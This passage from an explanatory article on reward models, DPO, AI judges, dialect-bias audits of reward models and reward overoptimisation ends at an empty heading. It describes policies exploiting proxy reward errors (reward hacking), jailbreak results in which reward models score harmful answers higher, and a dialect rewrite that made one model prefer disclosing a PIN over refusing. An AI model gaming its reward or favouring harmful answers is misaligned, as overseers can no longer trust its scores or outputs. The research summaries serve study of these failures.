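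Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases, with identical comparisons and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the bases narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without disappearing. Using a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. The choice of dataset made little difference, but more comparisons brought the two bases closer, and it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the gap.

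Two further results suggest that 100,000 comparisons are not always enough. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both of the others after that many. A large gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though this may be because those researchers used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

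The experiments suggest that a reward model reflects more than its annotators' choices. They are weaker evidence about language standards because they tested words for values but no dialect forms. Christian and colleagues think preference training handles style and tone well, so a bias against "next tomorrow" might fade faster than one towards "freedom".

Rare forms may be an exception, because few comparisons involve them. Before paying for any comparisons, a developer could check for the problem by measuring the probability each candidate base model assigns to each of the two forms in the same Nigerian letter.

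### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to obtain the highest scores after the KL penalty. The policy that does this best has a known form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability for the same answer. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives:

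r(x,y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. It therefore cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. Putting the expression into the earlier loss leaves a formula that contains the policy's own probabilities and no separate score:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln σ(β ln [π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x)] − β ln [π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)])

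Training on this loss makes chosen answers more probable and rejected ones less probable. The changes are larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as existing RLHF methods. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) names simplicity and stability as DPO's main advantages.

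DPO doesn't solve the pooling problem, because the 62% rate goes into the same equation. Suppose the starting model uses each form of the courier's reply half the time and β is 0.1. A policy that fits the pooled votes exactly will multiply the odds of the standard form by e^(0.49/0.1), or about 134, and so use that form more than 99% of the time, although 38% of the votes went against it. A policy trained to the optimum against a separate reward model would do the same.

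The equation also works in reverse: the difference between any two models' probabilities implies a reward. Christian and colleagues calculated the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, giving less weight to words that neither would use. "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" almost lowest. A developer could use the same calculation to see which spellings and phrases a round of training had favoured, even if nobody had released a reward model.

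### AI feedback and written rubrics

Developers can also have a language model make the comparisons, as in Constitutional AI. This *AI feedback* can be used in the same losses as human choices. Rafailov and colleagues call the human contribution "weak supervision" because people supply only the written instructions.

A language model can also grade an answer directly, as a *judge*. By 2025 this was an established way to train models and also to test them, as *SpecEval* does. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* found such grades inconsistent when the question was vague.

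A *rubric* breaks the question into criteria, each with a number of points. Suppose the courier company gives five points for the right delivery date, three for correct grammar and two for politeness. A judge that treats "next tomorrow" as an error would give an accurate, polite reply containing it seven points out of ten. A polite reply in standard English with the wrong date would get five. The rubric at least puts accuracy ahead of dialect, which pooled comparisons might not do. If the company changes the second criterion to "correct grammar in the customer's own variety of English", the first reply should get all ten, provided the judge knows Nigerian English.

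Whether that condition holds depends a good deal on the judge's pretraining text, and usually on the preferences of earlier annotators too. People also exercise judgement when they write the criteria, assign the points, select the judge and compare a sample of its grades with human grades. That comparison is the easiest step to skip and the only one likely to show that the judge handles the language variety poorly.

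Outsiders can dispute a published rubric. If a speaker of Nigerian English objects to the phrase "correct grammar", the company can rewrite the line containing it and run the judge again to see which scores change.

AI feedback may hide disagreement even more than pooling does. In the invented example, 38% of the human choices favoured "next tomorrow". An AI judge that mildly prefers the standard form might pick it every time, leaving no dissent in the data. When one side always wins, the Bradley-Terry formula has no finite solution, because widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss. The gap keeps growing unless something else limits it, such as a penalty on large scores.

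### Keeping the disagreement

Pooling loses information about who chose what. A developer can keep it by recording each annotator's group and training a separate reward model for each group. In the invented example, this would recover the two gaps of 1.10 and −2.20. Alternatively, one reward model could take the group as an extra input, so the context is no longer hidden.

Siththaranjan and colleagues provide some evidence for separate models, although they divided the data by task instead of by speaker. They used Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested each reward model on ordinary requests and on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chat system into giving a harmful answer.

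| Reward model | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness | Scores the harmful answer higher on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness data only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both, pooled | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Both, with a predicted spread and a cautious score | 66.2% | 13.4% |

Each separate model did better than the pooled one at its own task and much worse at the other. Someone would still have to decide which model to use for a given prompt, or how to combine them. Separate training also requires a label on every comparison, and developers won't have these labels if annotators understood the instructions differently.

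The last row shows the method that the paper proposes, distributional preference learning, which does not need labels. Instead of a single score, the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version predicts an average μ and a spread s, and replaces the Bradley-Terry equation with:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the result into a probability. A 62% preference within a single pair could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent or that two groups firmly disagree. The model therefore has to learn the spread from many comparisons, because a divisive answer gets mixed results even against alternatives that are clearly better or worse on average.

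The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves, with the rest due to hidden context. In the version with an average and a spread, the answers explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were pooled. The method had therefore detected missing context without any information about what that context was. A developer could apply the same test to comparisons of wording, then ask speakers of different language varieties about the answers with the widest spread.

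Detecting disagreement did not by itself make the scores safer. The version in the table, which predicts a chance for each of several possible scores, scored the harmful answer higher on 32.1% of jailbreaks when the researchers used its average score, which was worse than ordinary pooling. The rate fell to 13.4% when they judged each answer by the very bottom of its predicted range.

This caution makes sense for harmful answers, but it could be bad for dialect. A phrase that some annotators like and others strongly reject would have a low bottom score and lose to wording that nobody minds. If "next tomorrow" divides annotators more than the standard form does, cautious scoring would remove it even more reliably than the pooled vote would. For wording, the spread in scores is probably more useful as a reason to ask the customer than as a penalty.

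Group-specific models avoid that outcome, but someone has to define the groups. "Nigerian English speakers" could mean people who live in Nigeria, people who grew up there or people who say they speak the variety, and each definition would give a different score. Members also disagree with each other. In the invented example, the smaller group still chose the standard form 10% of the time.

Dividing the groups further soon leaves too little data for each one. If the smaller group supplies 100 independent judgements of the pair, the standard error on its 10% rate is three percentage points. Splitting those judgements into five subgroups of 20, each with the same rate, raises the standard error to nearly seven points for each subgroup. Separate models would therefore be least reliable for small language varieties, which are also the ones pooling serves worst.

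Personalised reward models estimate each user's preferences, for example from the user's own ratings. Other methods look for patterns of disagreement in the data. Luo and colleagues (2025), cited by Christian and colleagues, use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. These methods can work without named groups, but a developer still has to decide how many patterns to keep and how to score responses for a new customer who has rated nothing.

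Lambert and colleagues raise a different concern about personalisation: someone must decide which norms a model may adopt. Letting a customer in Lagos receive "next tomorrow" is an easy case, but it is harder to say what should happen when a manager's ratings teach the company's assistant to mark the same phrase as an error in other people's letters. A personalised score would accurately record the manager's preference, even though the people who wrote the letters had no say in it.

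## Testing what a reward model rewards in language

The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons. This accuracy measures agreement with annotators, but it does not establish *validity*, meaning that the score measures what the developer wants it to measure.

A reward model can agree with annotators and still be wrong about language. If annotators mistake "next tomorrow" for an error, penalising the phrase will raise the model's accuracy. Errors on rare forms also barely change accuracy. Suppose 50 of 10,000 held-out comparisons set "next tomorrow" against "the day after tomorrow", and the annotators chose "next tomorrow" every time. A model that always scored the standard form higher would get all 50 wrong, but its accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point.

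Some test labels do not record a person's choice. Many audits use RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons. According to Mire and colleagues, some of its "chosen" answers are the output of a strong language model, paired with the output of a weaker one. A reward model could get these pairs right by recognising the stronger model's style.

### The precedent of essay scoring

Testing organisations faced the same problem with software that grades essays. Programs such as e-rater, from the American organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), predict human graders' marks from measurable features of an essay, including its vocabulary and grammatical errors. The programs' marks often match a human grader's about as closely as two human graders' marks match each other, and the developers cited this as evidence that the programs worked.

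In 2014 Les Perelman, who had directed a writing programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built the BABEL generator to test essay-scoring software. It takes a few keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of long, uncommon words. Commercial scoring programs gave some of its essays high marks. The programs had learned features that usually accompany good writing by real students, and BABEL could reproduce those features in meaningless text.

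ETS pointed out that in important exams, such as the GRE for graduate school applicants, a person also marks each essay, and another person reads it if that mark differs greatly from the program's. Its researchers later built a filter to detect BABEL essays. The human reader is a good safeguard for the exam but doesn't make the program's mark valid, and the filter catches only one known kind of nonsense. During training, a reward model scores far too many answers for people to check each one, so its developers need to look for these failures beforehand.

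### A minimal-pair audit

A developer can find out how a reward model treats a language variety by scoring pairs of answers that differ only in variety. For the courier company, an audit of Nigerian English could go as follows:

1. Have speakers of Nigerian English write replies in two versions, one with a Nigerian form and one with the standard British or American form. Cover many forms and topics.
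2. Ask other speakers of the variety whether both versions mean the same and whether the Nigerian one sounds natural. Drop any pair that fails.
3. Score both versions as replies to the same message, first with the message in standard English and then with it in Nigerian English.
4. Count the pairs in which the standard version scores higher, and record the size of each gap.
5. Repeat the count for pairs of equal length, and compare the gaps with those for deliberately misspelled standard English.

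Suppose the company scores 400 pairs and the standard version gets the higher score in 260 of them, or 65%. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 400), about 2.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 70%. A model that treated the two forms alike would very rarely produce this result.

The calculation assumes that the 400 pairs are independent. If the writers had made ten versions of each of 40 sentences by changing only the customer's name, the audit might contain little more information than 40 pairs would. The interval would then be about 50% to 80%, and the company could not confidently rule out equal treatment.

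Length can also mislead the auditor, since "the day after tomorrow" has twice as many words as "next tomorrow". Suppose the standard version is longer in 240 of the 400 pairs and scores higher in 180 of those. In the other 160 pairs the two versions are equally long, and the standard one scores higher in 80. The standard version then scores higher in 65% of all pairs, but in 75% of the pairs where it is longer and 50% of those where the lengths are equal, which suggests that the model rewards length. A policy trained on these scores might still learn to avoid "next tomorrow", but adding more Nigerian English to the comparisons would be the wrong fix.

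Misspelled text is a useful control because a reward model could penalise anything that looks unusual. If random misspellings lower the score as much as the Nigerian forms do, the audit has not found a penalty specific to the variety. Yang used a similar control when testing language models on reasoning problems. Rewriting the problems in AAL lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while translating them into other languages or randomly changing characters lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Unusual spelling alone therefore does not explain those models' difficulty with AAL.

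### When 50% is the right target

An even split is the right result only if the company wants the score not to depend on the choice of language variety.

| What the score should reflect | Result the company should want |
|---|---|
| Grammar in the customer's own variety | About 50%, with small gaps, because both versions are grammatical |
| A style guide that requires internationally understood wording | The standard version higher in nearly every pair where the Nigerian form could confuse a reader elsewhere |
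| Matching the customer's variety | The Nigerian version higher after a Nigerian message, and the standard version higher after a standard one |
| Customers' preferences, if 60% prefer the standard version of every pair | The standard version higher in every pair, by a gap of about 0.41 |

The last row follows from the Bradley-Terry equation, in which a gap of 0.41 predicts that 60% of people will choose the standard version. A count of 100% would be correct here, but a model with gaps of 3, which predict that 95% of people will choose the standard version, would have the same count. The auditor therefore has to examine the gaps as well as the count.

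An even split can also result from strong preferences in opposite directions. A reward model might favour standard English in business letters and Nigerian English in casual messages, and an auditor who pooled the results could find no overall preference. Whether that difference is a fault depends on what the company wants.

### What *Rejected Dialects* tested

Mire and colleagues chose 17 reward models that had done fairly well on RewardBench and differed in size, training data and underlying language model. From RewardBench's 2,985 test items, they removed those that involved programming, because applying dialect rules would break the code. This left 1,843 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

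The software that produced the AAL versions applied ten grammatical rules and then ten rules that change spelling to imitate pronunciation. In an earlier evaluation, AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness.

The table summarises the results for the rewritten texts. Cohen's *d* expresses the average difference between paired scores in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

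| Test | Result across the 17 models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at picking the chosen answer | Lower in AAL for every model, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most |
| Mainstream and AAL versions of the same answer | Mainstream version higher for every model, *d* from 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Both versions as replies to a mainstream prompt | Mainstream version higher, *d* from 0.39 to 0.96 |
| Both versions as replies to an AAL prompt | Mainstream version still higher, *d* from 0.34 to 0.85 |

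The accuracy drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. It also affected safety judgements. Given "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a number. After the software changed the prompt to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and rewrote the answers, the same model scored "1234" above the refusal. Mire and colleagues picked this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur. The accuracy test is also valid only if people would make the same choices between the rewritten answers as between the originals.

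The tests with prompts in African American Language (AAL) are the most relevant to a developer who wants an assistant to match its users' language, because a suitable reward model would score the AAL reply higher after an AAL prompt. None of the 17 models did, and it made only a modest difference whether the prompt was in AAL or mainstream English. For the model with the largest effects, the preference for mainstream replies was 0.96 after a mainstream prompt and 0.85 after an AAL one. A policy trained on such scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English.

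### How far the result extends to real AAL

Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Most were tweets in AAL that someone had rewritten in mainstream English, and the rest came from other online sources and transcribed speech. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAL versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The effects ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of AAL.

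These pairs contradict any simple claim that reward models penalise AAL, but they are also an imperfect test. They had no prompts, so the researchers gave each model an empty one, and tweets don't look much like an assistant's answers. Unnatural rewriting may have exaggerated the penalty on the RewardBench texts, or the odd format may have hidden a penalty on the tweets.

A second analysis of the human-written texts used a dialect classifier instead of paired texts. Nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to texts with more features of AAL. Mire and colleagues think this partly reconciles the two sets of results. This analysis is weaker evidence than a paired comparison because texts with different amounts of AAL may also differ in subject and tone.

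The audit therefore gives strong evidence that these reward models penalise AAL generated by rules in an assistant's answers, but much weaker evidence about how they treat AAL written by people. Mire and colleagues call for AAL speakers to write pairs in the usual prompt-and-answer format, which would largely settle that second question.

Yang's 2026 audit tested whether a reward depends on how the user writes. It varied the dialect of the problem and kept the answer the same, so it doesn't fill this gap. On average, the ten models scored answers to algorithm problems higher when the problem was in standard English (by 0.43), and answers to logic and planning problems higher when it was in AAL (by 0.08 and 0.14). The difference for mathematics was indistinguishable from zero, as were the overall differences for two of the models. No problem type had an effect larger than 0.25 standard deviations.

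Further training could also change which variety a reward model favoured. One developer's reward models favoured standard English by an average of 0.41 when built on a base Llama model, but favoured AAL by 0.19 when built on an instruction-tuned version. An audit result for one version of a reward model may therefore not hold for the next.

### Scoring every word

Auditors can test vocabulary without writing any pairs. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced the "greatest thing ever" test, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary. They ran it on ten models, scoring about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. They call the highest-scoring tokens "optimal" and the lowest-scoring tokens "pessimal".

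Even two models from the same developer differed in what they scored lowest. One gave its lowest scores to slurs and words about violence, and the other mainly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals" in one model. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately in answers that annotators rejected. If so, training may have lowered the score of a group's name because annotators rejected hateful statements about the group.

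Common English words also tended to score higher in the study. This held for all ten models when the question was about the "best" thing, eight for the "greatest" and seven for the "worst". Because common words are often positive, the researchers then controlled for emotional tone. The effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect that word frequencies from pretraining affect the reward. If so, a regional word could score lower because it is rare, even if no annotator has rejected it.

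Yang's results suggest caution about that inference. Using the same method, Yang found that tokens which appeared only in dialect texts, such as "lil" and "wanna", scored 0.55 higher on average than tokens which appeared only in standard ones, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". These lists differ in much more than dialect, and "Calculate" may score low because it makes little sense as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Yet some of the same reward models gave lower scores when whole problems were in AAL. Scoring single words is a quick way to find suspicious cases, but the developer still has to test those words in sentences.

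### Measuring style and other features

Broader features, such as eloquence, need a different method. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied a small open reward model before and after its developers trained it on Anthropic's comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the score:

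r(text) = α + Σ β(feature) × [1 if the text has the feature, otherwise 0] + ε

Here α is the starting level for each prompt, β is the number of points a feature adds when the others are held constant, and ε is the remaining error. Training raised β for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered β for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. After training, eloquence alone still added 0.81 points on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2.

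The regression can't identify whose idea of eloquence the score rewards, because GPT-4 Turbo supplied the labels. If GPT-4 Turbo labelled only standard English as eloquent, a penalty on dialect could appear in the results as a reward for eloquence. An auditor could reduce this problem by adding a feature for each language variety and asking speakers of that variety to check the labels.

The trained model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on them. In 8% of the pairs, it had agreed with the annotators before this training and disagreed afterwards. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to ambiguous data. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators in 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed both times. Annotators may have made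 mistakes in those pairs, or the two models may share a bias, and agreement rates alone can't separate these explanations.

### Shortcuts in the data

A reward model can also learn facts about how researchers collected a dataset. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same kind of reward model on 25 different subsets of the data. Each comparison was part of 20 subsets and absent from five, so they could measure how much the model relied on having seen it:

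memorisation = average probability of the chosen answer if the comparison was in training − the same average if it was not

They then looked for features of the answers and annotators that predicted this difference. In the PRISM dataset, the strongest predictor was which language models had written the two answers. The reward models had learned the styles of the language models that people generally liked, and scored those styles highly in new comparisons. They did much worse when a person had preferred an answer from a less popular model.

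This shortcut could explain how a reward model comes to favour a word that no annotator likes. Suppose the most accurate language model in a dataset also overuses "delve". Annotators choose its answers for their accuracy, and the reward model learns to treat "delve" as a sign of a good answer. That would be compatible with Juzek and Ward's finding that readers showed no liking for the word, but nobody has demonstrated that this happened.

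In the other dataset, how people were recruited mattered more. The reward models were much worse at predicting unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the rest in English proficiency or choice of topics. They think the models learned something specific to the second wave, though their data can't fully separate the effect of the wave from that of education.

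Length and compliance were simpler shortcuts. In new comparisons, the reward models tended to score longer, more complex answers higher, and they had to memorise the cases in which people had chosen a short answer or a refusal. Verhoeven and colleagues cite earlier studies that found similar effects for length, formatting and style. They also cite experiments in which researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards surface features, often with little loss of quality in the trained policy.

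These results are associations, so they do not establish what causes a reward model's score. The main experiments used a model with only about one billion parameters, although a larger one from the same family led to the same conclusions. The results do show why an ordinary held-out test can be too easy. If the test comparisons come from the same language models and group of annotators as the training data, a shortcut that works in training will also work in the test. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend leaving whole groups of users, or all the answers from some language models, out of training.

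### Reward models in other languages

Tests in other languages began with *M-RewardBench*, for which Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench's prompts and answers into 23 languages with Google Translate. They had people evaluate the translations, removed prompts with several errors or ideas specific to English, and tested 25 models. Language models acting as judges scored an average of 3 percentage points lower than in English, while separate reward models and those implied by DPO scored more than 8 points lower.

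Accuracy varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. One reward model built on Llama was correct on 79.8% of comparisons in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. Models generally did better in languages with more available text, and better translations also improved accuracy.

Most of this benchmark tests whether a reward model can follow the content of an answer in Greek or Hebrew, and very little of it concerns what counts as good Greek or Hebrew. The same software translated the chosen and rejected answers, so any unnatural wording will often affect both. The exception is a smaller test that uses translations into and out of German and Chinese, rated by human translators. GPT-4o identified the better English-to-German translation 95% of the time when one was clearly better, but only 61% of the time when the ratings were closer, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

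Newer models have improved on these results. *mR3* (2025) trained reward models on data in many languages. Its best model averaged 85.04% across several tests, 4.21 points above a much larger multilingual model. Related reward models trained only on English led on the English RewardBench but fell behind in other languages. *CroCo* (2026) reports a reward model and a judge that outperform the baselines in the original benchmark.

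A more accurate reward model may still give scores that are not comparable across languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had four reward models and four language-model judges score the same content in 23 languages. Scores were systematically higher in languages with less text online, with Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic near the top and English, French and Italian near the bottom. For reward models, the rank correlation between the amount of available text and the score was −0.81.

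Score differences between languages matter when a developer accepts every answer above a fixed score. With one threshold for all languages, acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points, even though the models ranked over 90% of pairs correctly in many languages. In the safety test, one reward model accepted 23% of answers in English, where its accuracy was 93%, and 67% in Ukrainian, where its accuracy was 87%. An answer that accepted the premise of a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed.

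Accuracy does not reveal this problem because neither it nor the Bradley-Terry loss would change if every Ukrainian score rose by 8 points. A separate threshold for each language would correct the difference, but the system must then identify the language. Zhou and colleagues mixed English and Hindi in the same prompts, and a language detector classified 44% of them as English. The lower English threshold then applied to those prompts, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

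It is unclear how equal the translations were. Zhou and colleagues describe the M-RewardBench texts as professional human translations, but Gureja and colleagues say they used Google Translate and human checks. Translation errors could therefore explain some of the differences, but probably not all of them, because the pattern was similar across reward models and judges from several families.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that models give higher scores when they are less certain about a text, although language still affected the scores after the researchers controlled for uncertainty. Uncertainty can't always raise scores, because Yang found that AAL was harder for language models to predict than standard English, yet text rewritten in AAL received lower scores in Mire and colleagues' tests. A developer therefore can't infer the direction of a bias from how little of a variety appears in the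 training data.

### Language models as judges

A developer who replaces the reward model with a language model as judge needs to audit that judge too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style bias between 0.10 and 0.76 before correction, and warns that this bias could disadvantage models whose training text contained less markdown, the markup for headings and lists. The judges' tendency to reward longer answers varied between model families, so a correction designed for one judge may not work for another.

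*BabelJudge* (2026) automates part of such an audit. It takes a good reference answer in one of several languages, damages a copy in a controlled way and shows the judge the two versions in both orders. It needs no annotator because the original is better by construction. This is a sensible way to detect a judge that overlooks errors or favours whichever answer comes first. But using a dialect version as the damaged copy would be a mistake, because it would build into the test the assumption that the dialect is worse.

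Judging whether wording is natural still requires native speakers. *MENLO* (2025) collected 6,423 comparisons in 47 language varieties from people who judged how close each answer came to native quality. Language models were better judges when they compared two answers using a detailed rubric, but they were still less reliable than human annotators. Further training improved the models substantially, but they still fell short of the annotators. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tests a related ability, cultural awareness, across ten cultures.

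Dialect deserves a separate check because judges are language models, and *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that all ten language models it tested consistently penalised African American Language (AAL) and Nigerian Pidgin in housing-related judgements.

### Repairing a reward model

Training in the relevant language is the best-supported remedy so far. The results of *mR3* and *MENLO* support it, but those results cover accuracy and native quality, and do not test for a penalty on dialect. Other proposals target the language model itself. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) proposes activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals as it runs. Yang tried splitting text into single characters, in case the usual division into tokens was causing the difficulty with AAL, but the accuracy gap did not shrink systematically.

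For a reward model that should ignore the choice of variety, a developer could add the audited pairs to the training data as ties. With g as the gap between the two scores, each tie adds this amount to the loss:

−½ ln σ(g) − ½ ln σ(−g)

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. The added pairs would therefore push the gap between scores towards zero, although other comparisons could still widen it. If the audit suggests that length is part of the problem, the company should also include ties between longer and shorter versions.

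The company then needs new pairs to test the repair. A reward model that has memorised the tie between "next tomorrow" and "the day after tomorrow" may still penalise every other Nigerian form, so the new pairs should come from different writers and contain forms absent from the training data.

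## Training a model against the score

An audit can show that a reward model slightly favours one wording, but the last step of RLHF also affects how often the finished system uses it. That step can turn a slight preference into heavy use of that wording, even when the reward model reproduces annotators' choices exactly.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Rafailov and colleagues write the aim of this step, the highest score after the KL penalty, as:

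maximise E[r(x,y)] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The KL term is the average, over those answers, of ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. It is zero when the policy and the starting model give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. Developers usually subtract the penalty from each answer's score during training. If β is 0.05 and the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, that answer loses 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12 points.

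The policy is optimal when all the answers to a prompt have the same score after this deduction. Until then, it can gain by giving the better-scoring answers more often, which also increases their penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves for that balance in a few lines. The resulting formula, which underlies DPO, multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Because β divides the score inside the exponent, a small β makes small differences in score greatly change the answers' relative probabilities.

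Suppose annotators choose answers containing a certain word over equally good answers without it 55 times out of 100. The Bradley-Terry equation turns this into a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The starting model uses the word in 1% of its answers, or odds of 1 to 99. With β at 0.05, training multiplies those odds by e^(0.20/0.05), or about 55. The new odds are 55 to 99, so the word appears in about 36% of answers.

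| β | Training multiplies the odds by | Answers containing the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.10 | 7.4 | 7.0% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.02 | about 23,000 | 99.6% |

At β = 0.05, the policy stops at 36% because using the word more often would add more to the penalty than to the score. Using it in every answer would raise the average score by another 0.13 points but add 0.18 points of penalty. With no penalty, the best policy would always use the word.

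By the same arithmetic, training can nearly eliminate a form that annotators mildly dislike. If they choose the standard form over "next tomorrow" in 55% of comparisons, and the starting model uses "next tomorrow" in one reply in 100, the trained policy will use it in about one in 5,500.

These figures assume that the word adds the same 0.20 points to every answer, that the rest of the answer scores equally well with or without it, and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, developers usually stop sooner. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, tested a β of 0.04 as a strong penalty, but its rewards were on a different scale, so that value is not directly comparable with the 0.05 here.

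Real preferences may be weaker than 55 to 45 and still matter. The 52.4% that Juzek and Ward measured, if it is more than chance, would raise a word from 1% of answers to 6.5% at the same β. Their comparison of two Llama models can also be used to calculate how strong a preference would produce a known increase. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the Instruct version's, or 29 times as often. With β at 0.05, a preference of 54 to 46 would be enough to produce that increase. Nobody has shown that Meta's annotators had such a preference, but they could easily have had it without noticing.

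### When the score rises and quality falls

In the invented example, the reward model accurately reflects what annotators chose. Overoptimisation is a separate problem that arises when the reward model scores some answers wrongly and the policy learns to produce them.

The standard demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" judge. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which were used to train smaller proxy reward models. The researchers then optimised against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

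They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The number a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, best-of-n does best at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers, and the gold score is then 1.0 above the start. At d = 3, or about 22,000 answers, the gain falls to 0.75, although the chosen answers have higher proxy scores than at d = 2.

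Random error in the proxy explains part of this. The answer with the highest proxy score will often have a score that is too high by luck. If such errors were independent of quality and accounted for a third of the variation in proxy scores, true quality would rise by only two thirds as much as the proxy score. But under the usual assumptions about random error, true quality would never fall, and the gold score did fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors did not meet those assumptions or something else also contributed to the fall. One likely cause is that the policy had begun to produce kinds of text on which the reward model was unreliable. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a reason for using a KL penalty.

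The penalty helped less than expected in the 2022 experiments. At any KL distance, the gold score was the same with or without it, so using it was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on their settings. Larger proxies and more comparisons helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

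*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Correcting for length changed the relation between KL distance and quality but did not eliminate the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

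The 2022 paper found no clear rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

A developer should therefore let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the budget the data can support and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. In tests over that range, this rule fitted the peak gold scores much better than a straight line or a square root of M, but for the smallest proxy it was no better than a plain logarithm. The tests involved no policy training, only selecting or reweighting answers that a model had already written, and the gold judge was again a reward model.

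Using the gold model as the judge limits what these curves can show about language standards. If the gold model and the proxy both penalise "next tomorrow", a policy that stops using the phrase will appear to have improved. If the gold model had learned annotators' preference for formal or typical wording, the curves would not reveal it.

A limit on total KL distance also does not stop training from greatly changing how often a model uses a particular word. Raising the invented word from 1% to 36% of answers uses only 1.0 nat of KL, while the best-of-n experiments in 2022 went up to about 10 nats. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour while using little KL. A developer could therefore stop training well before the gold score peaks and still have changed the system's vocabulary.

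### OpenAI's goblins

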